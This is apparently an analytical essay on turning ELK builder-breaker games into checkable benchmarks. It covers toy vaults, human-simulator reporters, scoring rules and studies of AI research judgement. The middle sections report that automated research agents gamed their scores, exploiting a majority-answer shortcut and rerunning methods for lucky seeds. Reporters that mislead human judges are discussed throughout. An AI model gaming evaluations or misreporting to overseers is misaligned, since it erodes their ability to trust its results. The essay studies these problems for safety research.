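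Existence gets few points because so many bad reporters fit every label. There is still some reason to give it points, at least when the score is also a training signal. Li and colleagues made their tasks by taking a proved theorem and deleting one of its assumptions. Any counterexample to what remains must violate the deleted assumption, so they gave a weight of 0.2 to a proof of this violation and 0.8 to a proof of the full counterexample. Models trained with this partial credit solved about 49% of a validation set on the first attempt, compared with 43% without it. They also warn that the partial proofs are easier, so a model may learn to produce little else. For evaluation alone, it would be simpler to report the three claims in separate columns and let readers choose the weights.

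Giving a counterexample credit for every strategy it defeats fits how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used its own counterexamples. When a commenter on ARC's contest post sent in two rough proposals, ARC thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered both. But the rule works only if the strategies differ in kind. Otherwise, a counterexample that defeats fifty gate penalties with different exemptions would earn credit fifty times for one idea.

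A breaker's distinct ideas can be counted by the repairs they require, as bugs were in a security contest. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) had teams write software to a specification and then attack each other's programs. If one repair made several failing tests pass, the tests counted as a single bug, and teams that had found the same bug split the points. In one contest, builders dealt with 2,252 test cases in 375 repairs, and judges usually needed a minute or two to confirm that a repair addressed a single flaw. In ELK, a small revision of the strategy serves as the repair. Exempting ten gates answers all four of breaker A's worlds, so the four worlds count as one counterexample.

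Invalid submissions should also lose points. The automatic checker in that contest rejected 15,314 of 24,796 test cases, and an AI system can guess far more often than a team of people. If a valid counterexample earns 10 points and an invalid one loses 1, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 11. If an invalid one loses 5, the chance has to be above 1 in 3. A breaker that submits nothing scores 0, so the larger penalty also rewards a system for recognising that it has no counterexample. The penalty should apply only to final submissions, because testing ideas on the public checker is a normal part of the work.

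### A builder can only survive

A verified counterexample remains valid even if a better breaker comes along later, and anyone can rerun it to check. A builder's score can change, because it depends on who has attacked the strategy and how hard they tried.

Parker and colleagues scored a program's security by subtracting points for each distinct bug that breakers found. A program could therefore get the best possible score, 0, either because it had no bugs or because nobody had examined it closely. The organisers spread attention more evenly by shuffling the order in which teams saw the programs and capping the number of tests against each, but they acknowledge that breakers are not guaranteed to find every defect.

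In the builder's task, the AI system would receive the rules, the class of admissible worlds and the published counterexamples. It would submit a strategy as a program that reads only permitted variables and stays within the computing budget. The checker would run the program on a private collection of worlds, and then breakers would attack the strategy for a fixed time.

If 300 independent attacks all fail, the chance that the next attack of the same kind succeeds could still be almost 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attacks by one AI model are not independent, because they share the model's blind spots, so 300 of them give weaker evidence. They give no evidence about a kind of world that none of the breakers considered. A builder's result should therefore state which breakers tried, for how long and in which worlds, rather than just a percentage.

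If a builder proves that a proposal works, its score no longer depends on the breakers, but only for the worlds the theorem covers. For example, a builder might take the contest proposal to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, and prove that it works in the vault for any total number of hidden bits as long as each predictor adds at most four. That proof would deserve full marks for those worlds. A breaker could still win under ARC's rules with a case where a predictor adds more than four bits, so someone has to judge how much the covered worlds matter.

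If one system plays both roles, its strategies will look strong if it is a weak breaker. Skill in one role also doesn't reliably predict skill in the other. Without seeing a correct solution, OpenAI's o3-mini found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the programs in REFUTE, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve almost half of the problems from scratch. Models have improved a lot since that test in early 2025. In the security contests, by contrast, teams that had also succeeded as builders found more security bugs. Builders should face AI breakers from several developers and some human breakers.

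### Tasks that a system cannot remember

The ELK report and its counterexamples have been public for years, so a system may answer "human simulator" from memory. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by using recent contests, and they plan to keep adding new ones. It also helps that the contest site doesn't reveal the test cases behind non-trivial failures.

A private variant of ELK should change a detail that decides who wins, such as what the reporter can read in the vault with a penalty on gates, rather than just rename the diamond. A system that recites ARC's answer will then be right in only some of the variants. A large gap between a system's public and private scores would suggest that it was relying on memorized answers.

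Deleting assumptions from theorems is a way to make many variants. Li and colleagues turned 321,929 theorems into 575,039 candidate tasks this way. An ELK version could start from the theorem about predictors that add at most four bits and delete the four-bit limit. Sometimes the deleted assumption was unnecessary, so no counterexample exists. Some of these tasks are useful because they test whether a breaker knows when to stop.

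The organisers should also remove tasks that need no thought. Sinha and colleagues discarded 58 of 403 problems because a test generator written without access to the faulty program found a failure within a minute. This filter would remove the vault with a penalty on every gate, because a loop that tries the human simulator at *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on reaches *k* = 7 almost at once. The vault is fine for explaining the scoring, but a serious test would require breakers to invent a reporter or a kind of world that the toolkit doesn't contain.

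### How AI research judgement is scored now

Existing evaluations of AI safety research mostly measure either agreement with experts or results on benchmarks.

TASTE, the benchmark of research judgement, measures how often a model picks the same proposal as a researcher when given two. The proposals answer set research questions, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. Other researchers would pick the proposal that researcher preferred an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, at 60%, and the scores of all the others were consistent with guessing.

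The human figure is rough because often no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the remaining 18, whose proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to judge the builder-breaker game in English, where every strategy answers the same question.

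*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a breaker's skill. Most of the index measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments against a position match an expert's. The dataset has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, on subjects such as decision theory and AI risk, and one researcher rated nearly all of the arguments. The rest of the index covers logical consistency and decision problems. Because experts disagree with each other, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal model to score about 91 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, but was close to chance on TASTE. TASTE's margin of error, about 10 points either way, may explain part of the difference, but it would be unwise to treat either score as a measure of general research judgement.

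Anthropic's automated researchers instead try to improve a measured score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would when trained on true labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

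One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used contrast-consistent search, the subject of Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about arbitrary answers. The theorem doesn't apply directly because the agents combined contrast-consistent search with the weak labels. A breaker would still start from that theorem, whereas bad cases missing from the test data don't affect a benchmark score.

The agents also exploited the scoring. In the mathematics data, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak labels. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. A builder's access to a private collection of worlds should be about as limited. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was within the noise.

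Chen and colleagues extended this approach to ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents proposed training methods for a small model and tested them on three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

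The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 0.5 on one benchmark and 0.08 on another gets 0.2, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.29. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks gets 0 overall. A builder's score could use the same formula across different kinds of world, since one bad failure should weigh more than several easy successes.

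The agents' top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check that methods preserved general ability was lenient. Every winning method passed, even though instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

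Monitoring detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. Organisers of a builder-breaker task should therefore choose the random seeds for a learning claim after the breaker submits, and count every run.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked for more tasks of this general kind. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, calls on researchers to turn the conceptual challenges of alignment into measurable tasks. One suggestion is a test in which the judge doesn't see everything the AI does, as in the vault example. AISI also wants a benchmark for research advice, with evidence that scores don't just rise with computing power and training on checkable problems. A builder-breaker benchmark may struggle to meet that condition, because developers could train on its checkable problems.

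In 2022 Ought, a research organisation, offered $200 to $2,000 for each new type of task that an AI assistant might do for alignment researchers. One of its own examples is a short builder-breaker round in which the assistant proposes rewarding reporters whose answers tell people something about the world. When asked how this could fail, the assistant raises the same objection about hidden messages that ARC raised against similar contest entries.

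Another task in Ought's collection is to apply an abstract proposal to a real system. The example is to work out what the ELK complexity penalty would change for a GPT-style model with a GPT-style reporter. One sample answer is that the architecture largely fixes a network's complexity, so the penalty should apply to the total number of weights when engineers choose between architectures. Another is to penalise the number of non-zero weights during training. A checker could run both versions in a small world and report which reporter each one favours, but this wouldn't show which version is the right reading of the proposal.

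### How closely a score should follow expert judgement

Suppose experts rate a set of moves in English without seeing the checker's scores. How well the two have to agree depends on what people will use the score for. If both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve and have correlation *r*, the chance that they put a random pair of moves in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π:

| Correlation | Same order |
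|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

Fable 5's accuracy on TASTE corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, and the researchers' to about 0.75. The comparison is loose, because TASTE includes only pairs with a clear difference in quality. Still, 0.75 seems a sensible minimum for using a score to decide which submissions experts should read first. A score that replaces an expert's comparison should have a correlation nearer 0.95, and even then it would put one pair in ten in the wrong order.

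Those figures assume that the expert ratings are reliable. If two experts' ratings correlate at only 0.6, even a perfect score can't be expected to correlate with either expert above about 0.77, so averaging several experts' ratings is better. The sample also has to be large enough, because a correlation of 0.75 measured on 20 submissions is compatible with a true value from 0.46 to 0.90. To be confident that the true value is above 0.75, the organisers would need to measure a correlation of about 0.85 on about 50 submissions.

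Comparing average scores across AI models would be misleading, because newer models tend to do better at everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate. The experts should compare submissions from models of similar ability, and some of the moves should come from problems that nobody used in designing the checker.

A correlation can also disappear once a system starts optimising for the score. Experts and the checker may agree well on ordinary submissions but hardly at all on the top-scoring tenth, where a high score is more likely to come from a trick. Experts should therefore rate a fresh sample of the highest-scoring submissions in every round.

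## What is lost when a conceptual problem is made checkable

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defines *conceptual research* as research that neither experiments nor formal methods help much to evaluate. People can think and argue about it, but they can't check the answer afterwards. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism, but some alignment research also qualifies, such as identifying threat models or criticising methods that nobody can test yet. The definition depends on how people can evaluate an idea, regardless of the skill it takes to have it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

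By this definition, a builder-breaker task stops being conceptual as soon as a program can check the answers. That can be progress, since experiments can now address some questions about deceptive AI that used to be purely theoretical. But the programmer may have replaced the problem with an easier one of the same name. The program's output looks the same either way, so a person has to work out which has happened.

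Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and *fuzzy* if reasonable experts may disagree about the result. They consider judging what a measurable stand-in implies about alignment a fuzzy task, on which human judgement can be systematically wrong. A checkable task therefore still depends on expert judgement. Experts judge the task once instead of every move, which saves a lot of work, but a mistake in that judgement affects every result. A thousand counterexamples in a badly designed vault all share its flaw, so they shouldn't count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

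*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers the experiments on ten alignment failures, similarly acknowledges that even its benchmarks are only proxies for how a model would behave in deployment.

### Is a finished idea easy to check?

One critic of Carlsmith's distinction argued that ordinary science is full of conceptual steps too. Suppose one published experiment finds that neurons take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, and another finds that they take about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments gives the same two numbers. The critic's explanation is that one team wasn't measuring what it thought it was, which repeating the experiments wouldn't reveal.

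Carlsmith agreed that coming up with this explanation takes conceptual thinking, but thought that once someone had proposed it, others could probably test it. The critic objected that a person can usually check an AI reviewer's report that a paper is missing a key idea, but not a report that nothing is missing. Another participant suggested aiming lower, for a reviewer that raises every consideration it knows about, or is at least not much worse at this than human researchers. The critic replied that this still means hoping the training worked. Carlsmith thought the same difficulty arises when AI systems suggest improvements to AI itself, so it is no special reason for pessimism about alignment.

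Once somebody suspected that the toy vault's first predictor could ignore the diamond after tampering, flipping a single bit was enough to confirm it. But a vault that passes every test its designer has thought of may still have a similar flaw.

### What the programmer settles in advance

Christiano and colleagues leave "knowledge" undefined and don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem. They list seven signs that a model knew the relevant fact. For example, the fact has observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model understands how people use the relevant words. A counterexample with all seven signs is strong evidence against a strategy, but the builder may still argue that the model didn't really know, and a person makes the final judgment.

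A checker needs a rule, and its verdict depends on the rule chosen. The table counts how many of the human simulator's errors in the vault would qualify under each of three rules. When there is a second sensor, it combines the diamond bit *D* with another hidden bit *g*.

| Vault | Errors | The predictor's inputs determine *D* | The correct forecast depends on *D* | An internal value always equals *D* and affects the forecast |
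|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second sensor shows *D AND g* | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 or 4 |
| Second sensor shows *D XOR g* | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 or 8 |

The right-hand column depends on the predictor's circuit. A predictor that computes *D* and uses it for both sensors gets the higher number. Another can make identical forecasts by mixing *g* or the tampering bit into every step, so that no internal value always equals *D*. Even the strictest of these rules may be too loose, because a model can represent things it doesn't believe, such as an imagined scenario. *Two challenges for ELK* discusses how hard it is to distinguish a model's beliefs from its other representations. A better toy could apply several rules, award the round automatically only when they agree, and leave the remaining cases to a person, as in the English game.

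The human in a toy model is usually a program that the builder can read. If the builder knows that the human just repeats what the camera shows, they can penalise any reporter that does the same in every state, but nobody could write the equivalent penalty for a real person. Using a fixed program also rules out strategies in which people learn by doing experiments, which ARC's researchers allow. Friedl and colleagues simplify differently, by assuming that everyone makes the best possible use of their model of the world. This removes any advantage the AI would have just from being able to compute more, and several of ARC's counterexamples depend on that advantage.

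A task could restore some of the uncertainty about people by choosing the judge at random from a large family and hiding the choice from the builder. Paying real people to write the labels would be even more faithful, but rerunning the task might then give different labels.

The mismatch between human and machine concepts is harder to restore. In the vault, the programmer declares that "the diamond is there" means *D = 1*. It's reasonable to assume that human and machine concepts have something in common. *Core assumptions of ELK* notes that ELK allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien but assumes that it knows about the diamond and finds this knowledge useful. If the concepts had nothing in common, there might be no way that seems natural to humans to tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

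But two ways of keeping track of the same thing can still be very different. The post's example is finding the footballer Lionel Messi with a GPS device or by searching the internet. The device is useful because people move continuously, so his current location is a good guide to where he will be in a minute. The internet is useful because it has his match schedule. In the vault, by contrast, the human's diamond matches the predictor's exactly.

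Christiano and colleagues describe a much messier case, in which people blame illness on miasma, or bad air, while the predictor's model of the world includes viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the predictor should arguably report miasma, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. It shouldn't if someone poisoned the guests. ARC wouldn't accept a counterexample about miasma, because people's idea of it is too vague for an answer to be clearly wrong.

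A task could use a conceptual mismatch from history instead of one invented by a programmer. People used "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before they learned to distinguish them. The task could give the judge the old concept and the predictor the new ones, and have someone swap one mineral for the other. "The jade is still there" would be true in the judge's language but would omit a change that might matter to the owner. The experimenter would still know what had happened. Such a task can't cover concepts that nobody understands yet, because someone has to know the answers to score it.

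### True under some interpretation

A related objection comes from logic. An *interpretation* assigns a meaning to each word in a set of sentences, and Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A reporter could work out what the human would say, then look for a way of matching words to parts of the predictor's state that makes those answers true. For example, "diamond" might refer to the predictor's representation of eggs. The reporter would be translating faithfully, but using meanings chosen to fit the human's answers, so a guarantee that training always produces an honest translator wouldn't be enough.

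More labels and a penalty on complexity would eliminate many absurd dictionaries, but the human's mistakes would still favour a wrong one. Suppose the training set includes a tampered state with no diamond, which the human labels "yes". That label is false if "the diamond is there" means *D = 1*, whereas every label is true if it means "the camera shows a diamond". The vault's checker avoids this problem only because the programmer specified the correct meaning.

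The logician who raised this objection suggests training the reporter to imitate experts who study the inner workings of networks, and tracking each of the predictor's concepts from the moment it forms. The reporter would then have to use the predictor's structure, though it would also learn the experts' mistakes. A toy model could test part of this idea by scrambling the predictor's internal code in every run and withholding the key, so a builder would have to find the diamond from the structure alone.

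### Choosing the formal version

The programmer has also chosen what to formalise, which may be most of the work. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski recommends leaving problems in English while the key concepts are still confused, because this allows for several formal versions. The game then helps show which words need a better definition, but a player who is given finished definitions doesn't get to work this out.

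*Implications of automated ontology identification* shows how hard it can be to choose a formal definition. The paper proposes one for the task of matching a machine's concepts to human ones, and includes a safety guarantee. Its argument suggests that nothing can meet the definition, and the authors accept that a reader might conclude they defined the task badly. But with no guarantee at all, a program that returned random noise would count as a solution. The authors suspect that many other guarantees would have the same problem, though they have no formal proof of impossibility.

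The definition assumes that every question has a true answer. For diamonds, this means assuming that someone has already extended our intuitions to every strange case, and doing that may be most of the problem. One possible solution is to let the reporter answer "ambiguous" when, for example, someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it.

Task designers can restore this work by giving players the problem only in English and asking them to write the definitions themselves. People would then have to judge the definitions, which makes the task much less checkable. A compromise is to let a player propose a definition and have a program test it on cases whose answers experts agree on.

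### Are toy worlds fair?

A reader of the ELK report asked why a Bayes net should be a reasonable model of a human. ARC's researchers gave the same worst-case defence as for the predictor, saying that real people don't work that way, but alignment shouldn't fail in a world where they did. The reader then asked whether Bayes nets were really the worst case, since a method that worked for them might fail for messier minds. The researchers agreed that it might, but said the breaker had chosen Bayes nets because they are easy to think about, and could move on to something else once the builder had dealt with them. ARC had also considered other simple cases, such as minds that make deductions from axioms, and found that much the same counterexamples applied.

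Toy models work well for the breaker, who needs only one possible world where honesty is achievable and the strategy fails. They help the builder little, because a strategy that works in one simple world may fail in another. The fidelity lost by simplifying the problem therefore matters more when the builder wins than when the breaker does.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, complained in a comment that the builder-breaker game piles up speculative dangers. His example was a network trained on human data and then rewarded for approaching a diamond. Breakers tend to object that the network might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and to conclude that simple reinforcement learning won't work. Turner thought the network would probably have a concept of diamonds before it had a detailed model of its own training, so early training might lead it to care about diamonds.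 He wanted researchers to ask which conditions lead to each outcome.

Demski replied that the builder can respond to a doubtful assumption by running an experiment, but argued that a sufficiently large network may contain the unwanted motivation from the start, so training would need some way to favour the right one. Demski also doubts that we can learn much about far more capable networks by testing present ones, comparing this to trying to learn the landscape beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. Turner objected that the argument about large networks would rule out every possible loss function, even a perfect one. He accepted, however, that his main complaint was about how he had seen people play the game, and that an exchange in which the builder pressed the breaker on such details could be productive.

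Checkable tasks can make Turner's problem worse or better. If the checker accepts a claim that a bad reporter exists, the builder can't reply that training would never find it. If the checker requires a claim about what training would learn, the players have to run the kind of experiment Turner wanted.

Researchers also disagree about how close experiments should be to real systems. Some prefer to work on large models, because a lasting solution may depend on details of how those models behave, and because the work builds practical skill. Others reply that large models are so complex that a good result may have nothing to do with the idea being tested. They add that toy models are cheap, that more people can use them, and that researchers can discard a toy solution if it doesn't scale. One critic blames toy problems and hand-picked examples for slow progress in understanding the insides of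 neural networks.

For builder-breaker tasks, the case for studying a problem in isolation seems strong at the start of an investigation. In a toy vault, a researcher can add one hidden bit and see exactly what changes, which nobody can do with a large language model. The case is weaker once a method has succeeded, because the success may depend on an incidental feature of the toy model. For example, Redwood's best tampering detector learned from robbers who had fooled some sensors but not others.

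A 2026 proposal recommends looking for *structural proxies*, problems that already occur naturally in AI systems and arise from the same process as a feared future problem. For ELK, the suggested proxy is unfaithful reporting, where a model's account of something doesn't come from the part of the model that represents it. Training a model to give consistent answers would address only half of the problem, because the model might consistently describe the wrong picture of the world.

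Nobody designed the mismatch here, which is a clear advantage over a vault. But experimenters can't look up what the model represents, and problems unique to more powerful systems may not occur in present ones. According to the proposal, simplifying a problem can also remove what makes it solvable. For instance, a real diamond leaves many traces, but in the camera-only vault a missing diamond leaves none after tampering. ARC's worst-case rule still requires the builder to handle that case, but the loss matters to anyone who wants a method that works in practice.

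### Four kinds of task

| Task | Checkability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Game in English | low | high |
| Pseudocode | fairly low | fairly high |
| Small trained system | high | medium |
| Theorem | very high | from very low to medium |

The English game has the highest fidelity because players can question anything, including what "knows" means. Its fidelity is still imperfect because the SmartVault is a simple stand-in for more powerful AI systems. Christiano and colleagues say they are very rarely confused about whether a counterexample "really" defeats a strategy, but the fuzzy decisions in ARC's contest suggest that the game's checkability is low.

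Pseudocode is slightly easier to check. A reader can find contradictions in it, such as the wrong prior in the Game of Life example, but nobody can run it to see who wins. It keeps much of the problem's difficulty because the hardest functions are left empty and nobody has yet had to decide how a person thinks. It removes a little of that difficulty by fixing what the reporter receives and what the loss measures.

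Anyone can rerun a small trained system and compare its reporter with the hidden truth, though the result may vary with the random seed. The predictor learns its internal concepts, and training produces the reporter by gradient descent, so the programmer doesn't determine either in advance. Fidelity is only medium because the experimenters still write the world, the tampering and the correct answers.

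A theorem can be checked the most reliably, but its faithfulness to the original problem depends entirely on its definitions. A theorem about one vault with three hidden bits keeps very little of that problem. A theorem that holds for every possible judge doesn't need a model of people, whereas a trained system does. Theorems usually leave out learning, because it is hard to prove what gradient descent will find. A proof also doesn't test the theorem's assumptions. One remedy is to list the assumptions that each strategy's proof requires, and to count it as progress when someone replaces a sweeping assumption with a better-supported one.

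Checkability and fidelity therefore don't always trade off. A more general theorem can be more faithful than a narrow one and just as easy for a computer to check.

### Tests of fidelity

One way to test a toy model is to change a detail that the English left open and see whether the strategies keep the same ranking. In the original vault, the diamond is there if an odd number of the three hidden bits are 1. The English story fits equally well with a rule that requires at least two 1s, or one that requires all three, as when the bits record that the object is in the room, in one piece and genuine.

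The table compares three strategies from the earlier rounds. Each cell gives the direct translator's figure, the human simulator's figure, and which of the two the strategy favours. As before, the reporter can read the finished camera forecast, and the human's reasoning takes five gates.

| The diamond is there if | Reward for varied answers (bits of information) | Penalty on change (flips out of 64 that change the answer) | Penalty on gates |
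|---|---|---|---|
| an odd number of bits are 1 | 1 and 0.81: translator | 48 and 32: simulator | 2 and 5: translator |
| at least two bits are 1 | 1 and 0.81: translator | 24 and 20: simulator | 4 and 5: translator |
| all three bits are 1 | 0.54 and 0.99: simulator | 12 and 20: translator | 2 and 5: translator |

Rewarding varied answers does better than penalising change in the first two vaults, but the third vault reverses both results. A researcher who stopped after two might easily conclude that rewarding variety is the better strategy. In the third vault, an intact, genuine diamond in the right place is rare, so the honest answer is nearly always "no", while the simulator's answer is "yes" in just over half of the states. Under ARC's worst-case rule, a strategy fails if any vault defeats it, so both of these fail. Any ranking of their general promise based on the first two vaults would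 depend on an arbitrary choice about the diamond. The penalty on gates does well in all three vaults, but these have only three hidden bits, and the penalty is already known to fail with seven.

Another test is to translate a repair that works in the toy back into English and see whether it answers the original objection. In the original vault, the builder countered the random-seed reporter by rewarding answers that change whenever a single hidden bit flips. In English, this means the answer about the diamond should change whenever anything in the predictor's picture changes, even a cloud outside.

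The repair fails as soon as the vault contains one irrelevant hidden bit. The direct translator ignores that bit, so its answer depends on only three of the four hidden bits. A bad reporter can answer correctly when nobody has tampered, and otherwise reverse the correct answer whenever the irrelevant bit is 1. Its answer in tampered states then depends on all four bits, so it gets a higher reward than the direct translator even though it is wrong in half of those states. This weakness didn't show up in the original vault because every hidden bit there mattered to the diamond.

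The strategy of training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors does better on this test. Its English version, which is to keep the reporter similar from each predictor to the next, makes sense without mentioning bits or gates. ARC's objection about sudden changes in how a predictor works applies to both the English and toy versions. Someone who has never seen the toy should play the breaker in this test, because a person who knows the toy vault well may assume its convenient features when reading the English version.
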